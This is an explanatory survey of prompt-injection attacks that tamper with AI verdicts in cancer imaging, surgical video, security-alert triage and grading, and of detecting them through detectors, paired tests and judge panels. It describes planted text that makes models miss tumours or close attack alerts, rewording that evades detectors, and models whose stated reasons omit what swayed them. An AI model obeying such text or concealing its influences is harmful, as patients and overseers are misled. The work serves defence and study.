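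In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. There were three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. The researchers then repeated the test with text telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The text appeared in the request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

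| Model | Cancers missed without injected text | Cancers missed with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without the injected text, so nobody should have relied on them for diagnosis. But the text caused a large increase in missed cancers for all four models, and some increase with every type of image. Writing small or faint enough for a person to overlook worked about as well as obvious writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though faint writing was less effective on the two Claude models.

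The researchers also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content. This didn't solve the problem for three of the four models. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) points out that the second copy examined the same image. One likely reason for the failures is therefore that it read the same planted text. Telling the model to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the attack's success rate from 65% to 28%.

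A patient rarely wants a doctor to miss a tumour, so the motive here differs from that of an author or job applicant. Clusmann and colleagues consider blackmailers, malicious insiders and state-backed hackers, who would have to alter an image before the model received it. They could do so, for example, when an outside clinic sends a scan to the hospital on a disc. But someone applying for life insurance could have a personal reason to supply a scan that a model would call healthy.

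All the images in that study showed cancer, so it couldn't measure whether injected text also causes false alarms. A later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), did measure this. It gave four models 100 short clips and eight kinds of task, such as spotting a needle or a polyp. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL, the least resistant. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

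A separate test used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A caption saying there was no bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy on the clips with bleeding from 100% to 42%. A caption saying there was bleeding cut its accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. The captions contained no instructions, only a false finding, much like the false reports of earlier checks that mislead models reviewing code.

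Asking the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and amount step by step before giving a verdict had mixed results. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 50% to 37%. With only ten clips, neither change is reliable. The planted text also caused errors in the intermediate steps, so a doctor who read the model's reasoning would have found false observations that supported the false verdict.

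The surgical study shares two authors with the cancer study, so it is not an independent replication. Both tested models that are now old. EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden, describes a 2025 study by the same group in which ordinary text in pathology images could distort a model's judgment. This isn't verdict tampering, because nobody put the text there to deceive, but the model makes the same mistake of giving writing in the image weight that should go to the tissue.

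## Finding the injected text itself

A team that suspects verdict tampering can inspect the input for planted text, compare verdicts with and without the suspect text, or recheck a random sample of closed cases. Inspecting the input is the easiest place to start because the team doesn't need a second verdict or the truth about the case. Inspection can reveal an attempt, but it can't show whether the attempt changed the verdict.

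### How a detector scores a document

The simplest detectors search for phrases typical of injections. Many others are classifiers, small language models trained on examples labelled as injections or harmless. A classifier reads a document and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the document if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two such models a user's request and a piece of text, and asked whether the text was meant to make an assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

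Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold:

*true-positive rate* = injected documents flagged / all injected documents

*false-positive rate* = clean documents flagged / all clean documents

Raising the threshold lowers one or both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the usual overall score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen injected document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

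A detector can have a good AUC and still be useless in practice. If 20% of clean documents score higher than every injected document and the other 80% score lower, the AUC is 0.80. But a team that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean documents has to set the threshold above every injected document's score, so the detector catches nothing.

### Good overall scores, few catches

Something close to this happened in Liu's tests of fifteen classifiers and two small models from 2024 acting as judges. One set of tests used AgentDojo, a simulated assistant that reads calendars, emails and bank records. Liu ran the correct steps for each task twice, once without planted text and once with it, so it was clear which records were clean.

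| Detector | AUC | Caught at the default threshold | False alarms at the default threshold | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (classifier) | 0.82 | 58.6% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 73.1% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (judge) | 0.90 | 77.5% | 6.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 0.93 | 87.0% | 11.8% | 55.3% |

PIGuard gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a routine confirmation of a password change. Because clean records scored that high, no threshold could separate them from the injected ones. The figures in the last column are also slightly better than a real team could expect, because Liu chose each threshold using the same clean records used to measure false alarms. A real team would have to choose the threshold in advance.

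Results on one collection of attacks poorly predicted results on another. The next table shows the share of injections caught at a 1% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo, τ-bench (a simulated customer-service desk) and BIPIA (a collection of emails, tables and programming answers).

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
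| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its best result. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside business records. It caught 52.1% of the records containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the records containing instructions it hadn't been trained on. Training on the wording of an attack evidently didn't help when the surrounding material was new. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, did best on both simulations. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests.

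*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that a standard test can overstate how well a classifier detects malicious text. Fomin trained classifiers on a model's internal activity as it read texts from 18 datasets. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn from training and tested on it. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising a text's source rather than its content. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy.

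Detectors have the most trouble with harmless text that resembles an attack. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses ProtectAI's classifier, on a dataset whose harmless prompts contained words common in attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the scanner caught no injections, and at 5% it caught 0.3% of them.

Security teams handle a lot of text like this. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of injections caught with the share of alerts that are correct. It still flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. Adding 419 hand-written harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on similar hand-written prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but left the rate for the public prompts at 31%. Shire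 and Kim selected these prompts by topic as a stress test, so the rate for ordinary documents would be lower, though it may not be much lower for a team that reads incident reports all day.

### What detectors miss

Most of these tests used planted instructions to perform an action or an unrelated task. A false claim that a log entry is harmless contains no such instruction. On BIPIA, Liu's Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks in programming answers but only 1% of those meant to change how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu asked the judge about unrequested actions. Asking about attempts to influence the answer might have worked better, but Liu did not test this.

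The wording of a judge's instructions can matter a great deal. Fomin compared four versions, which caught from 11% of indirect injections (with 1.4% false alarms) to 93% (with 18.9% false alarms). The version that caught the most also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three classifiers, with thresholds set on one dataset and kept fixed for others. The classifiers missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the documents with planted instructions that changed a model's behaviour but did not sound harmful. The missed attacks had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007, so sending uncertain cases to a person would not have caught most of them. These classifiers would probably also do badly on a false approval in a log, which doesn't sound harmful either.

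Biswas also had a program reword injections to avoid detection. ProtectAI v2 then missed 87% of them, up from 65%, and Prompt Guard 2 missed 99%, up from 59%. But the rewording also made the injections less effective, so a detector can make an attack harder even when it fails to catch it. The original injections changed the target model's behaviour in 38.5% of cases, compared with only 15% to 20% for the reworded versions.

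If a detector is itself a language model, an outsider can also tamper with its verdict by adding text aimed at it to the document it inspects. When Biswas added such text, the share of attacks the language model missed rose from 71% to 81%. Two classifiers became much more likely to flag the same documents, apparently because the added text contained more of the vocabulary they associate with attacks. Using a classifier alongside a language-model judge may therefore limit the damage, although Biswas did not test the combination.

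### What an alert is worth

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when injections are rare. On AgentDojo, the Qwen judge caught 57% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 20 of 10,000 documents contained planted text, a detector with those rates would flag about 11 of them, along with about 100 clean documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 11 | 9 | 20 |
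| No planted text | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 111 | 9,889 | 10,000 |

Only about one alert in ten is real. In general, if *p* is the share of documents with planted text, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more injections improves this share only a little. A detector that caught all 20 would still raise 100 false alarms, so one alert in six would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 57% would make about half of the alerts real. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their best detector. They found that 89% of its alerts would be correct if one input in ten were an injection, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were.

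The alerts are still useful. A flagged document in the example is about 50 times as likely to contain planted text as a document picked at random, and a person could probably read all 111 flagged documents. But it would be wrong to reject their authors automatically, since nine in ten have planted nothing. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence, lowering the chance of planted text only from 0.20% to 0.09%.

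A person also has to decide whether suspicious wording is an attack or a description of one, because typical injection phrases appear in tutorials, software documentation and news articles too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched web data for such phrases and found 31,206 matches, then confirmed 15,387 as injections after checking the context.

### Removing the text

A team can remove suspect text before the advisory model reads the case. This can work well against familiar wording. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a filter based on keywords and patterns cut the rate at which models followed planted instructions from 87.7% to 12.6%, averaged over 17 kinds of injection and six models. The filter kept all the legitimate text, so none of that text can have matched its patterns. In a security team's files, some legitimate text would match, and the filter would remove it.

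Removing injected text can also discard evidence. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses the example of spam detection, where a filter should delete a planted instruction but keep the rest of the email for the model to classify. But that instruction may be the best sign that the email is malicious, and deleting it makes the email look more innocent to the model.

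Some defences that train or modify the model to resist planted instructions discard text without reporting it. The usual tests count only how often the model obeys, so a model that ignores an instruction and leaves it out of the answer gets the same score as one that correctly treats it as part of the material.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, by Hermon, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon (2026), presents a test that separates these outcomes. In one example, the researchers asked models to list the universities mentioned in a document and planted a question in it about which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The test had 1,168 examples of listing, counting, translating and editing. Security is the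 share of cases in which the model did not obey, and fidelity is the share in which it did not drop the planted text.

| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no added defence | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added defence | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

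None of the 48 configurations scored high on both security and fidelity. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but they handle planted text differently. Among the examples in which the undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the planted text, SecAlign led the model to process the text as part of its material in 54% and to ignore it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. A model that translates a planted question and also answers it still counts as faithful, so high fidelity does not always mean that the model resisted the injection.

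More training can reduce this trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for treating planted text as material to work on. On editing tasks that were not in that training, the share of examples in which the model dropped the planted text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed the text in fewer than 1%.

Defensive training can also make a model reject text that nobody planted. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time when undefended and 90% of the time after training with a defence called StruQ. A triage model with the same fault could skip real log entries when several arrive together.

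Hermon and colleagues also give a rule for deciding when to drop suspect text. Let α be the probability that the text is an attack, *C*<sub>sec</sub> the cost of letting an attack through and *C*<sub>fid</sub> the cost of losing legitimate text. Keeping the text has an expected cost of α*C*<sub>sec</sub>, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)*C*<sub>fid</sub>. Dropping is cheaper when

α > *C*<sub>fid</sub> / (*C*<sub>fid</sub> + *C*<sub>sec</sub>).

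In the example with 111 alerts, α is about 0.10 for a flagged document, so dropping the text is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do at least about nine times as much harm as losing legitimate text. The rule assumes that the team must either drop the text or keep it, but an advisory model can work from a cleaned copy while the team keeps the original.

### Treating the text as evidence

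The alternative is to count the planted text against the file. Legitimate files seldom contain text asking an AI judge for a particular verdict, so such a request can be strong evidence of bad intent. Some models already seem to treat it that way, which may partly explain Cloudflare's 99% detection rate for scripts full of notices to AI.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often harmless files contain similar text. Suppose a company checks a million files, of which 10,000 are harmful, and that 2% of the harmful files and 0.01% of the harmless ones contain a request for an AI to give a clean verdict. That makes 200 harmful files and 99 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the files with such a request are harmful. In a library of security research, perhaps 1% of the harmless files quote such a request. With the other figures unchanged, that makes 9,900 harmless files alongside the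 200 harmful ones, so the request is weak evidence because only about 2% of the files containing it are harmful.

Besides quotations and research samples, honest cases include notes that programmers leave for AI coding tools and attack-like instructions that people give their own assistants. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) includes harmless examples such as a list of files for software to ignore and a question about claiming a taxi fare that opens with an instruction to ignore most earlier prompts.

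The injected text may also come from someone other than the person being judged. A comment on a web page is evidence about the commenter, not the site's owner. NeurIPS put hidden instructions in papers, and one reviewer blamed the authors for them. If injected text automatically counted against a file, an attacker could get a rival's file rejected by planting text in it.

Counting the injected text as evidence therefore works best for malware, phishing and attack logs, as long as the text contains a request for a verdict and counting it only leads to a person examining the case. Removing the text works better when it has no role in the judgment or when its author is uncertain, as with hidden text in a manuscript or a comment on a shared document.

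A team can often both remove the text from the model's copy and report it separately. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that strips hidden text from manuscripts before any model or reviewer reads them, and logs what it removed and where. If the text in the file doesn't match the visible page, a person inspects the manuscript for tampering. Reports of suspect text should go directly to a person or a queue, because an advisory model relaying them could leave them out.

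Neither response works well against false technical remarks like those Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested. Such remarks look like honest comments, so they are weak evidence of an attack, and deleting every comment would also discard true explanations. Checking the remarks against the program is more useful.

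## Telling tampering from a model's ordinary inconsistency

To find out whether planted text affected a verdict, a team has to compare that verdict with the one the model would have given without the text. But models also change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so one changed verdict may be very weak evidence of tampering.

### The paired test

A paired test compares the verdicts on the same case with and without the suspect text:

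1. The model judges the case as it arrived.
2. Someone replaces the suspect text with neutral text and leaves the rest alone.
3. The same model judges the altered case, with the same instructions and settings.
4. After doing this for many cases, the team counts the changes in each direction. Some cases are harmless only with the suspect text, and others only without it.

Some defences for AI agents use similar logic. *CausalArmor* (2026) measures a passage's influence by removing it and comparing the model's outputs. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether an agent would have taken an action without the untrusted text, but it covers only tool use, so it wouldn't catch a false verdict in a written answer.

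Judging every alert twice is cheap for a team whose software has already filtered its alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, about 85 alerts a day reached the model and each call to Gemini 4 cost about $0.009, so a second call for each alert would add less than a dollar a day.

### Choosing the replacement

The simplest way to neutralise suspect text is to delete the field that contains it, but this can also delete evidence. Suppose an intruder runs a malicious program and adds a false claim of approval to its command line, which also shows what the program did. The model may clear the case because of the claim, then clear it again because the command line is missing. The two verdicts match, so the tampering goes unnoticed. Deletion can also change the verdict misleadingly, because an empty field may itself look suspicious.

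A matched replacement keeps the evidence and swaps the claim for text of similar length and format that is irrelevant to the verdict. Matching the length and format matters because even irrelevant text can change a verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, addressed this problem with a placebo. They asked models to compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software, and kept the summaries fixed while varying the labels. Some runs had no labels, some had true labels, some had swapped labels, and some had the placebo, a credible badge that carried no information. If a verdict changes with swapped labels but not with the badge, the change comes from the labels' content rather than their presence.

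Some cover stories have no obvious neutral version. For example, if a system requires engineers to justify emergency access, an irrelevant justification makes the record suspicious, and a plausible one may itself be the attack. The test also depends on someone identifying the right text to replace.

### How often verdicts change anyway

The background flip rate is how often a verdict changes between two versions of a case for reasons other than tampering. Part of it comes from models giving different answers to identical inputs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models each compare pairs of answers ten times, at the setting meant to make their output repeatable. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable model. Most flips were on close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on one benchmark, but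 about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found an average flip rate of 13.6% for two small OpenAI models, using 29 pairs of good answers and 50 runs per pair. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and the rate for one question was 56%. These runs used a more random setting and shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the flips reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

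Repeating identical inputs can badly understate the noise in a paired test. In the triage study, a repeat run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, yet the background flip rate in its paired experiment was about 10%. The study doesn't explain the gap, but small differences in the input may change the verdict on borderline cases even when exact repeats do not. Similarly, Yagubyan found that a rewording of the instructions that kept their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. A team should therefore measure its background rate by comparing two different neutral versions of each case.

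### Counting changes over many cases

If the suspect text has no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, like heads and tails. The exact McNemar test calculates how surprising the observed imbalance would be. Let *b* and *c* be the numbers of changes in the two directions, *n* = *b* + *c*, and *m* the smaller of the two. When *b* and *c* differ, the p-value is

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

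where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The table shows two possible results from 200 pairs.

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only with the suspect text | 12 | 18 |
| Harmless only with the neutral text | 8 | 4 |
| Same verdict both times | 180 | 178 |
| Share of verdicts that changed | 10% | 11% |
| Exact McNemar *p* | 0.50 | 0.004 |

Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as 12 against 8 about half the time, but one at least as large as 18 against 4 only about once in 230 tests. Both results have nearly the same total number of changes, so a team that tracked only the total would miss the difference. In the second result, the suspect text cleared about 14 more cases than it kept open. The test can't show which cases these were, because some of the 18 changes probably come from the model's ordinary inconsistency.

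The team has to retest every case that contains the suspect text, whatever the first verdict was. Cases that the model cleared might hide an attack, but if the team retests only those, verdicts can change only towards "harmful". If 5% of verdicts flip for trivial reasons, 1,000 cleared cases will produce about 50 changes in that direction and none in the other, even if nobody has tampered with the model's judgment.

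Injected text can affect verdicts even when the results look balanced, because the model may follow a planted command in some cases and react against it in others, and these changes may cancel out. The total number of changed verdicts would then exceed the background rate, so it is worth checking too.

### What the triage study's pairs show

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used simulated attacks on a large company's network. The researcher ran each simulation with and without fixed strings in fields an attacker could write to, such as command lines and the justifications for emergency access. Most of the strings were commands or imitations of software output. In the first test, planted text reached Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed a case because of it. In the second test, the strings filled every field the attacker could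 write to. They led Flash-Lite to close one case and leave open three others that it had closed without them. They did not lead Gemini 4 to close any cases.

These results fit the view that plain commands no longer work well on newer models, but the numbers are small. One change against three gives a McNemar *p* of 0.63, which is no evidence that the strings had an effect in either direction. A method that worked 20% of the time would still fail in all 13 cases about one time in 18.

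Such strings are a weak test, according to the study. In its stronger test, an attacker model wrote a string, saw only the verdict and tried again. Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases with no planted text. Of the other 27, the attacker got it to close 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases with no planted text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the rest on the first attempt and no others in three more attempts. The successful strings were plausible explanations, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging session.

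Repeated attempts also give background flips more chances to look like successes. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of closing a case for trivial reasons, 57% of cases would close within eight attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>), almost exactly Flash-Lite's rate. That estimate is too high, because the 10% background rate includes changes in both directions, and random flips would have closed more of Gemini 4's cases after the first attempt than actually closed. Still, the experiment needed a control with eight attempts using harmless text.

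A separate part of the study comes closer to making that comparison. The researcher replayed the strings on a small model trained for triage, which the attacker had never tested. The model closed 28% of the attack cases without planted text, 28% with the fixed strings and 36% to 40% with the attacker's explanations. The fixed strings changed the input without raising the rate, so the explanations probably had a real effect on this model, though a much smaller one than the 56% suggests. The comparison is rough because the attacker had written strings for only 34 of the 46 cases.

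### What one changed verdict means

An analyst often has a single case and wants to know whether tampering caused its verdict. Suppose 1% of cases contain tampering, and a paired test changes the verdict in 70% of those and in 10% of the rest. Of 10,000 cases, 100 contain tampering, and the verdict changes in 70 of them. It also changes in 990 of the 9,900 cases without tampering. Only 70 of the 1,060 changes, or about 7%, come from cases with tampering.

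The answer depends heavily on how common tampering is and how unstable the verdict was. In the table, the 70% stays fixed and the other two figures vary.

| Chance of tampering before the test | Background flip rate | Chance of tampering after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 88% |

The paired test is therefore much more useful on cases that are already suspicious. The detector in the earlier example flagged 111 documents, and about one in ten contained planted text. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's instability, a changed verdict raises the chance of tampering for one of those documents from 10% to 44%. A 44% chance would usually justify asking a person to read the document, but it wouldn't justify accusing the author.

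The average background rate can mislead for a particular case, because verdicts flip more often in close calls. The analyst can estimate the rate for that case by having the model judge several neutral versions of it a few times each. If the verdicts split between "harmful" and "harmless", the case was borderline and the change is weak evidence of tampering. If every neutral version is always judged "harmful" and the version with the suspect text is always judged "harmless", the evidence is much stronger.

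In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions. Repetition removes only random variation, though. If a model reacts to a harmless quirk of the original wording, it will do so in every run.

A reliable change in the verdict shows only that the text affected it. A true explanation can rightly change a verdict too, so someone still has to establish whether the case was harmful.

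### Swapping the reference answer

Another test leaves the suspect text alone and changes what the model should compare it with. Suppose a model marks quiz answers against an answer key. An entrant who doesn't know the answer might submit text designed to pass whatever the key says. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, call this a blind attack. For a given question and submission, the chance of acceptance is the same for any two reference answers *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>:

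P(accept | *a*<sub>1</sub>) = P(accept | *a*<sub>2</sub>).

One method grades each submission twice, first against the true answer and then against a deliberately false one, such as "penguin" for the name of a band. A correct answer passes only the first check, and a submission that fails the first check is wrong. A blind attack passes both because its success doesn't depend on the answer, which is how the method detects it.

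The researchers tested seven models on 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The table shows, for five of the models, how many attacks and how many correct answers each accepted.

| Model | Attacks accepted, one check | Attacks accepted, both checks | Correct answers accepted, one check | Correct answers accepted, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
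| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

The method worked almost perfectly for the stronger models. Llama 3.1 8B also accepted few attacks, but only because it rejected most answers, labelling 375 of the 600 correct ones as attacks.

These results are weaker evidence about planted text than they seem. Plain injected commands had mostly failed in early trials, so the researchers tested a different attack, in which the entrant submits a reworded version of the question. For the first check, they told the model to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", which may explain why o1 accepted 599 rewordings. For the second, they told it to accept a submission that matched the question even if rephrased. This in effect described the attack to the detector, so the experiment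 doesn't show how well the method would catch an attack that nobody had anticipated.

Most of the verdicts that matter here, such as those on a security alert, a manuscript or a CV, also have no reference answer to falsify. The method suits cases where a separate record should determine the verdict, such as the refund request in which the user told the model to go by the order record. If a team changed the authorised amount in a test copy and the model still approved the buyer's figure, the record wasn't determining the verdict.

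A triage team could adapt the idea by copying the suspect text into the log of a known, obvious attack. If the model clears that log too, the text is overriding the evidence. Liu and colleagues did not test this variant, and it would miss text that tips only borderline cases.

### Asking another model

A second model can help because, as Subramanian found, a note that often fools one model may not fool another of similar accuracy. If two such models usually agree and then disagree about a file containing suspect text, the text is one possible reason.

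But models also disagree about ordinary cases. Yagubyan's two judges gave the same majority verdict on only 76% of questions. With a background disagreement rate of 24% and the other figures from the single-case example, only about 3% of disagreements would be due to tampering. Those questions were unusually close, so the background disagreement rate would be lower for a typical mix of cases. Running the paired test on both models would still be better than comparing their verdicts once. A change in only one model is then easier to interpret, because each model serves as its own control.

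Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Adding more than five models brought almost no benefit. If *N* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

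*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much evidence as 3.6 independent judges, and adding more judges with that correlation cannot raise the figure above five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Choosing models from different families or varying the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

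Neither study was about planted text, which could make the problem worse because every model on the panel reads the same false claim. If ten models all accept a forged approval, they will all give the same false clearance. A team also can't rely on one resistant model to catch the others' mistakes, because a model that resists one kind of planted text may be vulnerable to another.

### Whether the model's reasons reveal the influence

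The easiest test would be to check whether the model's explanation mentions the suspect text. Sometimes it does, as when one of Brown and colleagues' judges openly deferred to the expert. An explanation that relies on the planted claim is good evidence that the claim affected the verdict.

A judge's explanation that doesn't mention the injected text is poor evidence that the text had no effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues had six older models choose between two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as old and the other as new, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model's reasons mentioned the labels in those tests. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them in about half of their reasons on the factual questions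 but almost never on the creative writing. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of such labels, found no mention of them in any justification.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning more often discloses what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier work found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

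Much of this never reaches the person reading the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) took 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
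| Neither | 11.8% |

An analyst who saw only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in two-thirds of the cases. How often models mentioned the hint varied widely with its type. Models that followed a professor's opinion mentioned it in both places 58.8% of the time, so a forged claim of authority may be one of the easier influences to spot. A word search is a crude measure, since a model can mention a professor without saying that the opinion determined its answer, or describe the hint in other words.

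Accurate citations aren't enough to tell tampering from ordinary inconsistency either. In the triage study, a small model trained to cite the events behind its verdicts wrongly closed about a fifth of the attack alerts, even though the events it cited almost always belonged to the attack.

A team can learn more by comparing the explanations for the two versions of a case. For cases in which a swapped label left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed and whether it now used language that suited the label. Such a comparison could expose planted text that softens a summary without changing its conclusion. Explanations also vary between runs, so the team would first need to know how much they differ between two neutral versions.

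Tapwal and colleagues also tried to make the explanations more trustworthy by having the model write notes on each summary, citing passages from the source document, before stating a preference. The model then had to score the summaries from those notes without editing them. This made both the verdicts and the explanations markedly less sensitive to labels. The method may help less in triage, where a planted claim is part of the file and the model can cite it as evidence.

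## Estimating how many cleared cases were false

A team can monitor the whole stream of verdicts and estimate how many cleared cases were harmful. Unlike searching for planted text or comparing verdicts with and without it, this doesn't require the team to know roughly what the attacker wrote. But the estimate includes false clearances from every cause, so a rise in it doesn't prove tampering.

### Why false clearances go uncounted

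Suppose an advisory model receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are attacks. The table compares an ordinary day with a day when planted text gets ten more attacks cleared.

| | Ordinary day | Day with tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts flagged | 990 | 980 |
| Attacks among the flagged alerts | 90 | 80 |
| Alerts cleared | 9,010 | 9,020 |
| Attacks among the cleared alerts | 10 | 20 |
| Share of alerts cleared | 90.1% | 90.2% |

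Twice as many attacks get through, but the share of alerts cleared rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The number cleared varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 30, so nobody would notice ten more.

The analysts investigate only flagged alerts, so every attack they confirm is one the model flagged. They confirm 90 attacks on the ordinary day and 80 on the other day. The detection rate calculated from their records is therefore 100% on both days, although the true rate fell from 90% to 80%. If the number of confirmed attacks stayed near 80 for a couple of weeks, the team could be fairly sure that the fall was not due to chance. But the number would also fall if attackers sent fewer attacks.

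Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes first described it in 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients who screened positive. Researchers often overlook it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

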